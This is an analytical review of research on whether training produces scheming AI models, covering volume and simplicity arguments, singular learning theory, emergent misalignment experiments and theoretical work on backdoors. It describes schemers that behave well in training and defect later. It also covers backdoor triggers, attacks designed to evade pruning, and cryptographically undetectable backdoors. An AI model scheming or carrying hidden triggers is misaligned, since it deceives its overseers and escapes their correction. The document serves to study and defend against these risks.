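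In the main experiment, networks learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits using 10,000 training images. Mingard and colleagues identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows about 10^30 functions. They drew a million samples with SGD and a million by random sampling. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For these functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling.

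Only about one in 10^25 of the possible labellings of the 100 test images makes three or fewer mistakes. These low-error functions still dominate because random weights produce them so much more often than others. The correlation also held for several other optimizers and for networks that classified clothing or film reviews.

This is good evidence that volume matters, but it has limited bearing on scheming. Mingard and colleagues could compare the two probabilities only for functions common enough to appear in their samples, and they only conjecture that SGD avoids the rest as strongly as random sampling does. They also treat two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 test images. An honest model and a schemer would both give the expected answers, so this method would count them as the same function.

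### Guessing weights until they fit

A more direct test avoids the infinite-width approximation. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks with several methods that do not use gradients. The simplest, called guess and check, repeatedly draws random weights until a network fits every training example. With very small training sets, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. This supports the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalize mainly because good solutions fill much more of weight space than bad ones, and that SGD's biases matter less.

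Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, an unusually large range. This made the network's scores so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network fitted the data, and SGD almost stopped learning. The size of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because scaling a layer of these networks up or down doesn't change which class they choose.

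Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guess and check to tell 0s from 7s using 16 images. With large starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. When they started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, it improved nearly all of them. SGD must therefore be biased toward some of the weights that fit the training images over others.

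The size of those preferences depended on the network's shape. Making networks wider improved SGD's results but hardly affected those of guess and check, so the benefit of width came from the optimizer. Making them deeper hurt guess and check, and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged. However, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that for products of matrices, guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth. These results don't seem to support a general rule about architecture.

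### Reconciling the experiments with larger data sets

Guessing takes so much computation that Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training images. Even with two classes, a random function fits 32 labels only once in about 4 billion attempts. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used methods from molecular physics to estimate volumes with much more data. In many of their tasks, the networks with low training loss that filled the most volume generalized at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one example, however, the effect disappeared for wide enough networks.

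In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the amount of data explains the disagreement. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so volume is a count of weight settings. To estimate how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and updates the estimates as it goes. The walk is less likely to move to combinations that seem common, so it also reaches rare ones. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are correct up to a constant factor. The longest of these runs took 27 days.

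The table gives their results for the smallest network, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The third column gives the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training data. The error ratio is the error rate of such a typical network divided by that of gradient descent on the full training set.

| Data | Training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Error ratio |
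|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Across all three network designs and both data sets, gradient descent's lead fell from 21–30 percentage points with 30 training images to 5–14 points with 600. With more data, the networks that fit the training data also became more alike in test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as data accumulate. This fits the earlier finding by Mingard and colleagues that SGD and random sampling agree more closely when training sets are larger.

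The reconciliation is plausible but incomplete. Most of the decline came between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, small-batch SGD's lead shrank in only three of the six cases. A gap measured in percentage points also tends to narrow as both methods approach 100% accuracy. For one network design on MNIST, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when trained on 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when trained on 600. The ratio also rose for the other two designs on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

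Still, volume explains a large part of generalization in these networks. A typical network that fits 600 MNIST images classifies 75% of new images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, and gradient descent adds another 13.5 points. Volume is therefore a useful first estimate of what training will find, but it can be quite inaccurate because it ignores the optimizer. Pakman and colleagues note that networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones, and that they did not set out to model large-scale training.

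### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Sampling cannot measure these volumes for a large network, so researchers instead estimate the size of the region around one trained network. Huang and colleagues measured how far they could move a network's weights in each of 3,000 random directions before the training loss exceeded a cut-off. The volume depends on the average of these distances after each is raised to the power n, where n is the number of weights. In a network with 270,000 weights, a region only 10% wider in every direction has more than 10^11,000 times the volume. Huang and colleagues use such differences to explain why SGD avoids the bad solutions close to its path.

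*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports a similar comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained with added mislabelled examples still fitted the original examples, but these networks usually had much less volume around them. Additions of only about 3% noticeably reduced the volume.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) developed a more accurate way to estimate the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would fall in the region around a trained network where behaviour barely changes. Belrose also co-wrote the critique of counting arguments. The region usually contains networks whose predictions differ from the trained network's by less than 0.01 nats on average. The older method samples random directions, which mostly miss the few long directions that contribute most of the region's volume, so its estimates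 are far too small. Scherlis and Belrose use information that the optimizer Adam records during training to favour the longer directions, then correct for the uneven sampling.

They tested the method on an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one version normally on CIFAR-10 and trained another to also do badly on a poison set. The poisoned network ended with a smaller volume. Its volume was larger for much of training, but fell below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation images and the poison set also diverged strongly. The difference was visible even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, which both networks handled equally well.

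That last result is encouraging for safety, because it reveals a bad property without an example of the bad behaviour. This probably works because a network must store extra information to be wrong in a particular way on many images, which leaves fewer of its weights free to vary. But a scheming model need not memorize many wrong answers. It could use the same knowledge as an honest model to pursue a different goal, and in that case this experiment gives no reason to expect its volume to be smaller.

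### What a comparison of schemers and honest models would require

Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming, but they compared only networks that overfit with networks that generalize. None of the other volume experiments above compared a scheming model with an honest one either. These experiments therefore support using volume in the argument, but they do not show which side it favours.

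Comparing the volumes of schemers and honest models would require very precise estimates. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing Pythia 31M, a very small language model, from its starting distribution is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. If schemers had a thousand times the volume of honest models, the exponent would change by 3, or about one part in 120 million. Estimates from single directions vary by thousands to millions of orders of magnitude, and they say it is unclear how close their totals are to the truth. Their figure for Pythia corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits a computer normally uses to store one. Either the estimated probability is much too low, or training has moved the weights to values that the starting distribution almost never produces.

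Precision would not be enough by itself. A developer could train a model to scheme on purpose and measure the volume around it, but the argument concerns the total volume of every region that contains schemers, including those with other goals and other ways of scheming. Scherlis and Belrose also show that volume is only one part of the odds. For two kinds of network, A and B, that fit the training data,

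ln(probability of A / probability of B) = ln(volume of A / volume of B) + ln(density of A / density of B)

Here density is how much more often training ends in a region than random starting weights would fall there, averaged over the region. If SGD had no bias among networks that fit the training data, the last term would be zero. Peleg and Hein's results show that it isn't zero for small image classifiers, and we can't assume it would be zero for schemers.

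The experiments also start from random weights, whereas developers usually shape a language model's behaviour by training it further after it has learned to predict text. That further training starts from one particular set of weights, which already encode many concepts and habits. The relevant volume is therefore the region that training can reach from those weights. Honest models could fill more of that region even if schemers filled more of the whole space, and the reverse is also possible.

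## The argument that simplicity favours misaligned goals

If we count weight settings instead of goals, the number of possible goals cancels out, and the result depends on whether a schemer or an honest model has the shorter description. Evan Hubinger has argued since 2019 that training favours simple models and that misaligned goals are often simpler. The argument started from double descent, the finding that test error can fall again as a model grows past the size needed to fit its training data.

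### What Hubinger inferred from double descent

In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019), Hubinger argues that test error peaks when a network can only just fit its training data because there may be only one realistic way to fit it. A much larger network can fit the same data in many ways, so the result depends on which one SGD selects. Test error falls as networks grow past the peak, so Hubinger concludes that SGD tends to find solutions with low test error, and takes this as strong evidence of a built-in bias towards models that are simple and quick to run.

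A preference for simplicity might favour learned optimizers, also called mesa-optimizers, which are models that search for actions that serve some goal. Search can replace many separate rules, just as a short chess program that looks ahead can replace a huge table of good moves. The preference would also apply to the goal itself. If the developers intend a complicated goal and a simpler proxy leads to the same behaviour in training, the model may learn the proxy.

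A follow-up post, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), explains why this should still matter as models grow. In Bayesian statistics, starting assumptions have less influence as data accumulate, and Hubinger had heard people infer that inductive biases would become negligible in large-scale machine learning. Hubinger replies that every model past the interpolation threshold fits the data perfectly, so any further improvement must come from inductive bias. If that bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, larger models that fit perfectly are simpler than smaller ones. By "simpler", Hubinger means lower in "essential complexity", which leaves out the noise in the weights, since a larger network has more weights. Hubinger offers no way to measure this complexity.

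In the comments, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that larger models are more complex, so if double descent implies otherwise, something strange is going on with double descent. Shah accepted that the effect occurs in some situations but doubted that it occurs in most realistic ones, and another commenter pointed out that early stopping removes it. Later work on regularization mostly supports these doubts about the peak. Hubinger answered that larger models could still have better inductive biases even if test error improves smoothly with size. That is possible, but smooth improvement is much weaker evidence for it, because larger models can also improve simply by fitting the data better.

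Shah also expected powerful AI systems to have far more training data than they could memorize, so the behaviour of models past the threshold would hardly matter. This has turned out to be right for the main training of large language models. Shah did not think that having so much data ruled out learned optimizers, since humans also take in far more data than they can memorize and still pursue goals.

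Perhaps the most damaging objection came from the commenter John Maxwell, who noted that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe. The evidence from double descent concerns smoothness, but the case for learned optimizers relies on description length. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth. A penalty on large weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the model smoother. Maxwell adds that even if SGD did favour short descriptions, it might find compressible functions that are not optimizers.

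### Training that depends on its path

Hubinger developed the argument further in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He assumes training so varied and demanding that any model which does well must fully understand what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then behave perfectly: one with the intended goal built in, one whose goal is to find out what the developers want and do it, and a schemer.

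The order in which a model learns things may affect which of them training produces. Hubinger calls this high path dependence, and cites copies of the language model BERT that researchers fine-tuned on the same data, which sometimes behaved very differently on related tasks. With low path dependence, similar training runs produce much the same model. Evidence for this includes grokking, in which a network gets an arithmetic task wrong for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm, and the agreement Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both cases.

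If the path matters, a model starts with rough proxy goals, such as running to the right in a game where the coins are usually there. Training improves both its goals and its knowledge of the world, but on hard tasks knowledge brings the larger gains. At some point the model knows more about what its developers want than its goals reflect, and training can close this gap in three ways:

- It can correct the proxies one by one, though each correction brings a smaller gain than the last.
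- It can replace them with a pointer to the model's knowledge of what the developers want. The pointer has to be exactly right, and a duckling that follows the first thing it sees shows how a simple pointer can fail.
- It can extend the proxies into the distant future. A model that wants coins for ever has a reason to do whatever training rewards now, so that it can collect coins later.

Hubinger thinks the last change is the easiest and brings the largest immediate gain. It would also be hard to reverse, because a schemer behaves equally well in training whatever its long-term goal is, so training would do little to change that goal.

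One reader of the talk doubted that the change is so easy. A model must be able to plan over long periods before it can have a long-term goal, and some proxies make sense only at a particular time, such as "start wrapping up" near the end of a task. The model's goals might also improve along with its knowledge, since it presumably learns what its developers want because this improves its behaviour. Hubinger's account depends on intuitions about which changes are small, and the talk reports no experiment that measures their size.

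### Adding up the parts of a model

If the path doesn't matter, Hubinger compares the finished models by description length, using a simple sum:

complexity of model = world model + optimization procedure + goal

Every model that performs well needs a good world model and a good way of planning, so Hubinger treats these as equally complex across models and compares only the goals. A model with the intended goal built in must store all of that goal's details. A model that points to the developers' wishes needs to store less, and a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal. The schemer's advantage grows as the intended goal becomes more complicated.

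If the intended goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and the simplest long-term goal takes 50, a schemer seems to save 950 bits. But the same reader pointed out that a schemer has to represent the intended goal to imitate it, so its world model already contains those 1,000 bits. An honest model with the same world model can refer to that description instead of storing it again. The comparison is then between a reference to the intended goal and a reference to the schemer's goal, and there is no obvious reason for one to be much longer than the other.

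Carlsmith makes a similar point and estimates how many parameters a schemer's simpler goal could save. If a model has 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), 50 bits are enough to refer to any of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer would save at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how SGD favours simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters, 50 parameters are negligible. If instead each extra bit halves the probability that training finds a model, as in the program-counting argument, 50 bits make the schemer about 10^15 times as likely. Hubinger describes developers as some number of bits "underwater" and says it is unclear how many. Ten bits, a factor of about a thousand, might be manageable, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamental change in training. Carlsmith does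 not assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity, and the disagreement is partly about how much each bit changes a model's probability.

Carlsmith also separates several meanings of "simple". One is the length of a program that does what the network does, which depends on the programming language. Another is the number of parameters the network uses for an algorithm, which is more closely related to something SGD has to economize on. Some people call a hypothesis simple merely because it has a high prior probability, but in that sense "schemers are simple" only repeats the claim that schemers are likely. When we count parameters, scheming may require extra ones, because the model needs some way to reason about when to cooperate and when to stop.

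The usual reason for expecting simplicity to help also applies less clearly to goals. A preference for simple patterns improves predictions if the patterns in the world are simple, but there is no true goal in the world for a model to predict. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a strong preference for simple goals would mean that training on a game about coins should produce a model with that goal, which Carlsmith doubts. One could reply that concepts used often in training are easier to turn into goals, but that would also favour the intended goal.

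### The extra computation that scheming takes

Hubinger accepts that a preference for speed would count against schemers. An honest model can pursue its goal directly, while a schemer must first work out that behaving well now will serve its goal later. That reasoning takes extra computation even if it takes no extra space in the weights.

However, Hubinger expects developers to move away from a strong preference for speed because that preference would make models worse. The evidence is again double descent. In one translation experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues, the smallest transformer that could fit the training data had the worst test error. This is weak evidence about speed, since a smaller transformer has fewer parameters as well as using less computation, and the height of the peak in test error depends on regularization. A better reason to expect this shift is that developers pay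 for larger models and longer reasoning when these improve performance.

A milder penalty could apply to the computation used on each input, for example by rewarding shorter written reasoning. Hubinger thinks this might discourage scheming on easy inputs, where the extra reasoning would add noticeably to the total. It would help less on hard inputs, which need a lot of reasoning anyway.

### Accuracy against simplicity in singular learning theory

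The most developed mathematical version of the simplicity argument comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and collaborators have worked out over the past two decades. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior distribution over weights and multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by exp(−nL), where L is its average loss on n examples.

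Consider the region of weight space around one solution. Settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the solution's loss end up with little probability. The region's total is therefore roughly exp(−nL) times the volume of settings within 1/n of that loss. If the extra loss is a sum of k squares, one for each of k weights, then each of these weights must lie within about 1/√n of its best value, and the volume is proportional to n^(−k/2). Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the region's free energy, apart from smaller terms:

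nL + λ ln n

Here λ, the learning coefficient, equals k/2. The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan, the mathematician Murfet gives the example of a model with ten weights. A solution that fixes all ten has λ = 5, and one that leaves two free has λ = 4. In neural networks, weights interact in more complicated ways, but a lower λ still means more nearby settings work almost as well.

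The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the λ term grows only with log n, so the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. For example, if a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than an accurate one but a λ lower by 50, the preference shifts from the simple solution to the accurate one as n grows.

| Examples | Cost of the simple solution's extra loss | Cost of the accurate solution's extra complexity | Lower free energy |
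|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | Simple, by 476 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | Accurate, by 309 |

The preference switches away from the simple solution at about 670,000 examples. Because free energy is a logarithm, the preference is overwhelming on both sides of the switch. At 100,000 examples, the odds in favour of the simple solution are about 10^207 to 1.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this to alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. They suppose that the accurate solution is aligned and the simple one is a shortcut that follows the developers' specification on most inputs. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut could plausibly take fewer effective parameters. Training could then settle on it even if aligned behaviour fits the data better than anything else. Compressing a model to run on a phone might make the problem worse,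 since compression also trades some accuracy for simplicity.

More data would eventually remove such a shortcut, but not a schemer that behaves perfectly in training. If two solutions have equal loss, the first term cancels and the odds in favour of the one with lower λ are n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference in λ. With a difference of 1 and a million examples, the odds are a million to one, and more data of the same kind would increase them. The formula would therefore strongly favour either schemers or honest models, depending on which had the lower λ, and nobody has measured that.

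Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, who trained small transformers to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. Training first approached a solution with low estimated λ and later moved to one with a higher value, as the theory would suggest. But the simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one memorized its training tasks, so a preference for simplicity was helpful in that case.

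### Doubts about applying the theory

Skalse (2023), in *My criticism of singular learning theory*, argues that a low λ need not mean a simple function, because λ depends on how the weights represent functions. Skalse gives the example of a polynomial learner that stores the coefficient of x⁴ as one weight, the coefficient of x³ as a product of two weights, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. The only training example is x = 1, y = 1. Skalse claims that the learner favours x⁴ over the simpler constant function 1 because x⁴ has a lower λ.

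A commenter disputed this, and the example does not work as stated. The loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Changing the weight for x⁴ always changes that sum at the same rate, so the loss behaves like a single square near any exact fit, and λ is 1/2 for both functions. The general point still holds, because someone could design a learner in which a complicated function fills a large region of weight space. A defender of the theory agreed that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize well. Skalse expects low λ to correlate with simplicity in real networks, but considers this an assumption that the theory does not prove.

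The theory does show that a Bayesian learner's expected error exceeds the minimum by about λ/n when n is large, as *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* points out. With λ = 50 and 100,000 examples, the excess is 0.0005 nats. Like the classical bounds, this result concerns average error on the training distribution.

Another critique, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, questions whether real networks ever have enough data for the formula to hold. The formula applies in the limit where the number of weights stays fixed and the number of examples grows indefinitely. In the worst case, the number of examples needed could grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights. The formula also works best when a solution's directions divide cleanly into those that matter and those that don't. In real networks' weight matrices, importance declines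 gradually from one direction to the next, and the critique finds that the theory then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

Developers also train networks with SGD rather than Bayesian learning, and Murfet tells Filan that no one has yet rigorously justified applying results about one to the other. His group found four or five distinct stages in the training of a language model with three million parameters, mostly invisible in its loss curve, but says it is still unclear whether the theory's predictions matter for very large models. For now, the free energy formula is useful for stating the simplicity argument precisely, but it gives no estimate of how likely misaligned goals are.

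### A coin that was always on the right

In goal misgeneralization, a model stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The standard example is Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agent, which learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. This is consistent with "go right" being the simpler goal, but the experiment did not measure simplicity. Going right may instead have been easier to learn early on, because it brings the agent closer to a reward throughout the level. Hubinger describes a classifier trained on red shapes of one kind and blue shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, it classifies by colour rather than shape. Colour is evidently easier for such a network, but someone who hadn't seen the result might have guessed either way.

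The result also counts against the idea that training can't produce complicated goals. Moving the coin in a small share of training episodes was enough to correct the agent. Suppose that running right adds one unit of loss in 2% of episodes. Under the free energy formula, even if its λ were 50 lower than that of pursuing the coin, the advantage would disappear after about 25,000 episodes. This estimate is rough, since an agent's behaviour affects its own training data, but it shows how quickly a small share of informative episodes can outweigh simplicity when the wrong goal affects behaviour in training.

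### Narrow training that spreads

Emergent misalignment is a more surprising case. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave on unrelated questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%.

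A model that gave bad advice about money but was otherwise normal would also have fitted the training examples, so something favoured the broader change. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. A research update on the same project, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they produced the narrow version with bad medical advice. They penalised changes to the model's answers on other subjects, and the resulting model gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

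A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution was more efficient, reaching a low loss with a smaller change to the model, and more stable when they disturbed that change. One explanation in the discussion of the update is that a narrow solution has to detect when the subject is medical, while a general change of personality applies everywhere. According to another comment, a narrow model also incurs a large loss whenever it fails to recognize a medical question, because it then gives the harmful training answer a very low probability.

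This is the best evidence here that training can favour a broad, simple change over a narrow, conditional one. It also suggests that what counts as simple depends on what the model has already learned. A model trained on human writing has presumably learned what a malicious character sounds like, so fine-tuning only has to make that character more likely. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the original model's internal activations, before any harmful fine-tuning, helped to predict which questions would later produce misaligned answers.

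*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and subject. None gave better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. This looks like low path dependence, though varying the learning rate explores only a few of the paths training could take.

Other results make the effect look less general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. If training found the simplest solution first, we would expect the broad change to come earlier. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to details of the data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples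 seemed to reverse it almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates depend heavily on who or what judges the answers, and describes the cause of the spread as still contested.

Soligo and colleagues also note that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a survey registered before the result was known. The broad solution looks simpler in hindsight, but the experts' intuitions about simplicity did not help them foresee it. Intuitions about the simplicity of goals in much more capable models are probably no more reliable.

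The effect also doesn't clearly support the case for schemers. The training data were harmful, and the models misbehaved openly. A schemer behaves well in training and badly later, and fine-tuning seemed to avoid that kind of conditional policy in these experiments. But a general aim such as "do whatever training rewards" could produce conditional behaviour without a separate rule for each condition, and none of these experiments tested how easily a model would acquire such an aim.

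## Spare capacity and hidden backdoors

A model that behaves well in training but badly after some later signal has to store an exception as well as a rule. This suggests, but does not prove, that a network with little spare capacity has no room for hidden behaviour. Researchers have studied this idea mainly through backdoors, where an attacker makes a model misbehave only on inputs that contain a secret trigger.

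### Removing idle neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) argued that successful backdoor attacks imply "spare learning capacity". They reproduced three attacks, including one that made a face-recognition network identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker chose. In the face and speech networks, the trigger activated neurons that were almost inactive on ordinary inputs.

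This suggested pruning as a defence. Liu and colleagues removed the least active neurons from one layer until accuracy on ordinary inputs had dropped by about 4%. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. But they also designed an attack that evades pruning by making the same neurons handle both ordinary and triggered inputs. Stopping that attack required both pruning and further training on clean data.

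Backdoors can end up in working neurons even when the attacker doesn't intend it. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports that pruning did not reliably remove backdoors from spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses, because the trigger used neurons that also did normal work. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found similar weaknesses in networks that nobody had attacked, and pruning did little to remove them. So hidden behaviour doesn't need an idle part of the network, and a thousand-bit rule would be a negligible addition to a large model.

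### Capacity left over after the task

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives "spare capacity" a precise meaning. Suppose an attacker takes some spam emails, adds an inconspicuous mark, labels them "not spam" and slips them into a spam filter's training set. The attack succeeds if the trained filter handles ordinary email correctly but lets marked spam through, however much clean data the developer uses.

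Memorization capacity is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that the hypothesis class can label in all 2^k ways while still agreeing with the true rule on ordinary inputs with probability 1. VC dimension is defined similarly but doesn't require agreement with the true rule. Memorization capacity therefore measures only the capacity left over after the original task, and it is never larger than the VC dimension.

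Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack of this kind is possible if and only if the memorization capacity is at least 1, counting only sets of inputs that the attacker's permitted marks can produce. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k different triggers at once. The number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoned examples can be a tiny share of the training set.

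For example, suppose a linear classifier has three features, and the third is always 0 in ordinary data. The first two produce scores between −5 and 5. A weight of 10 on the third feature doesn't affect the score on ordinary inputs. But if an attacker sets that feature to 1, the score is at least 5, so the classifier always answers positive.

The same hypothesis class can be vulnerable to backdoors or safe from them, depending on the data. Linear classifiers through the origin in 1,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of 1,000. Their memorization capacity is at least 950 if ordinary inputs lie in a 50-dimensional subspace and a margin separates the two labels, but it is zero if the inputs fill a solid convex region. Even a classifier with two weights can contain a backdoor if the task uses only one of them.

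Another of the paper's examples comes closer to the original intuition. Suppose the true rule labels points on a line yes or no and switches labels s times, and the class allows up to d switches. The memorization capacity is then at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because each isolated exception uses two switches. If s = 2 and d = 10, an attacker can plant at least four exceptions.

The intuition about leftover capacity is therefore right, but a developer can't tell from a model's size how much capacity is left over. Even zero leftover capacity wouldn't guarantee that the training data would expose a hidden change. When the data fill a solid region, slightly tilting a linear boundary changes the answers in a thin wedge. The wedge has positive probability, so enough clean data would expose the change, but a real training set might contain no example from it. For language models, ordinary text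 is a minute fraction of all possible strings, which looks much more like the subspace than the solid region.

### A game with a random trigger

A defender may not be able to detect a backdoor by inspecting the model alone. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant backdoors in certain models so that no efficient inspection can reveal them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for one class of deep networks, even unlimited computation hardly helps, because networks with and without backdoors have almost the same distribution.

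Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore study an easier task, in which the defender has to decide whether one particular input is a trigger. They define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f from a given class.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
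4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender can examine the whole model and run it on as many random inputs as needed. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

The trigger must be random because otherwise nothing distinguishes the original model from the backdoored one. An attacker could take any two models that nearly always agree, pick an input on which they differ, and call either model the original.

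The order of the steps also matters. Consider a class in which each model answers "yes" to exactly one input, so the VC dimension is only 1. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, f could be the model that answers "yes" to the trigger, and f\* one that answers "yes" to some other random input. The backdoor would then change the answer on the trigger from "yes" to "no". Whether given f or f\*, the defender would almost always see a model with one random "yes" and an unrelated input to which it answers "no", so the defender could only guess.

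### Detection by majority vote

A defender with unlimited computation can win with high probability if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. No strategy can guarantee more than the larger of 1/2 and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the best guarantee is between 98.5% and 99.95%.

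The defender tries to predict what the original model would have output. To do this, the defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect model, trains a new model on them, and runs it on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and flags the input if most of the new models' outputs differ from the suspect model's.

In the example, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. With probability at least 80%, a sample contains no input on which f and f\* differ, so it gives no evidence of the backdoor. Given such a sample, a learner predicts f's answer on a random input with an error rate of at most d/m, or 0.5% here, where m is roughly the sample size.

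If the suspect model is the original, at most 0.5% of the votes are wrong on average, so the majority is wrong in at most 1% of cases. If the model is backdoored, the majority can be wrong only if contaminated samples make at least a quarter of the votes wrong, or the learner's errors do. With enough votes, contamination almost never does this, because the expected share of votes it makes wrong is at most a fifth. The learner's errors do so in at most 2% of cases. The suspect model is equally likely to be original or backdoored, so the defender fails at most about 1.5% of the time.

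The proof also relies on the random trigger here. The learner's error rate is an average over inputs, and it applies to the trigger only because the trigger is drawn at random, independently of f. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input that the new models get wrong.

### When computation is limited

The optimal learner in this proof takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learner, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size, the defender can use that instead. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided the trigger is rare enough.

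The converse fails, because some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues' first example is a large collection of random functions. Any two differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker can't find a backdoored function that nearly matches the original, and the defender wins by never raising the alarm. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn the functions. The proof assumes that every program can query a shared source of random answers, but they conjecture that a version without this assumption exists.

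Decision trees are a more natural example, since detecting a backdoor in them takes no learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, the chance of reaching a particular leaf halves with every different test on the way to it. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, the defender can flag any input that reaches its leaf only after 17 or more different tests. An ordinary input does this less than 1% of the time, but the trigger for a backdoor that affects fewer than one input in 10 billion almost always has to reach such a deep leaf. Christiano and colleagues call this a "mechanistic" defence, because it examines how the model computed its answer.

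Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can disguise a backdoor in a general circuit so well that no efficient defender can detect it noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the full circuit and the trigger. Neural networks are about as expressive as circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every possible network. This worst case requires deliberate disguise, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise.

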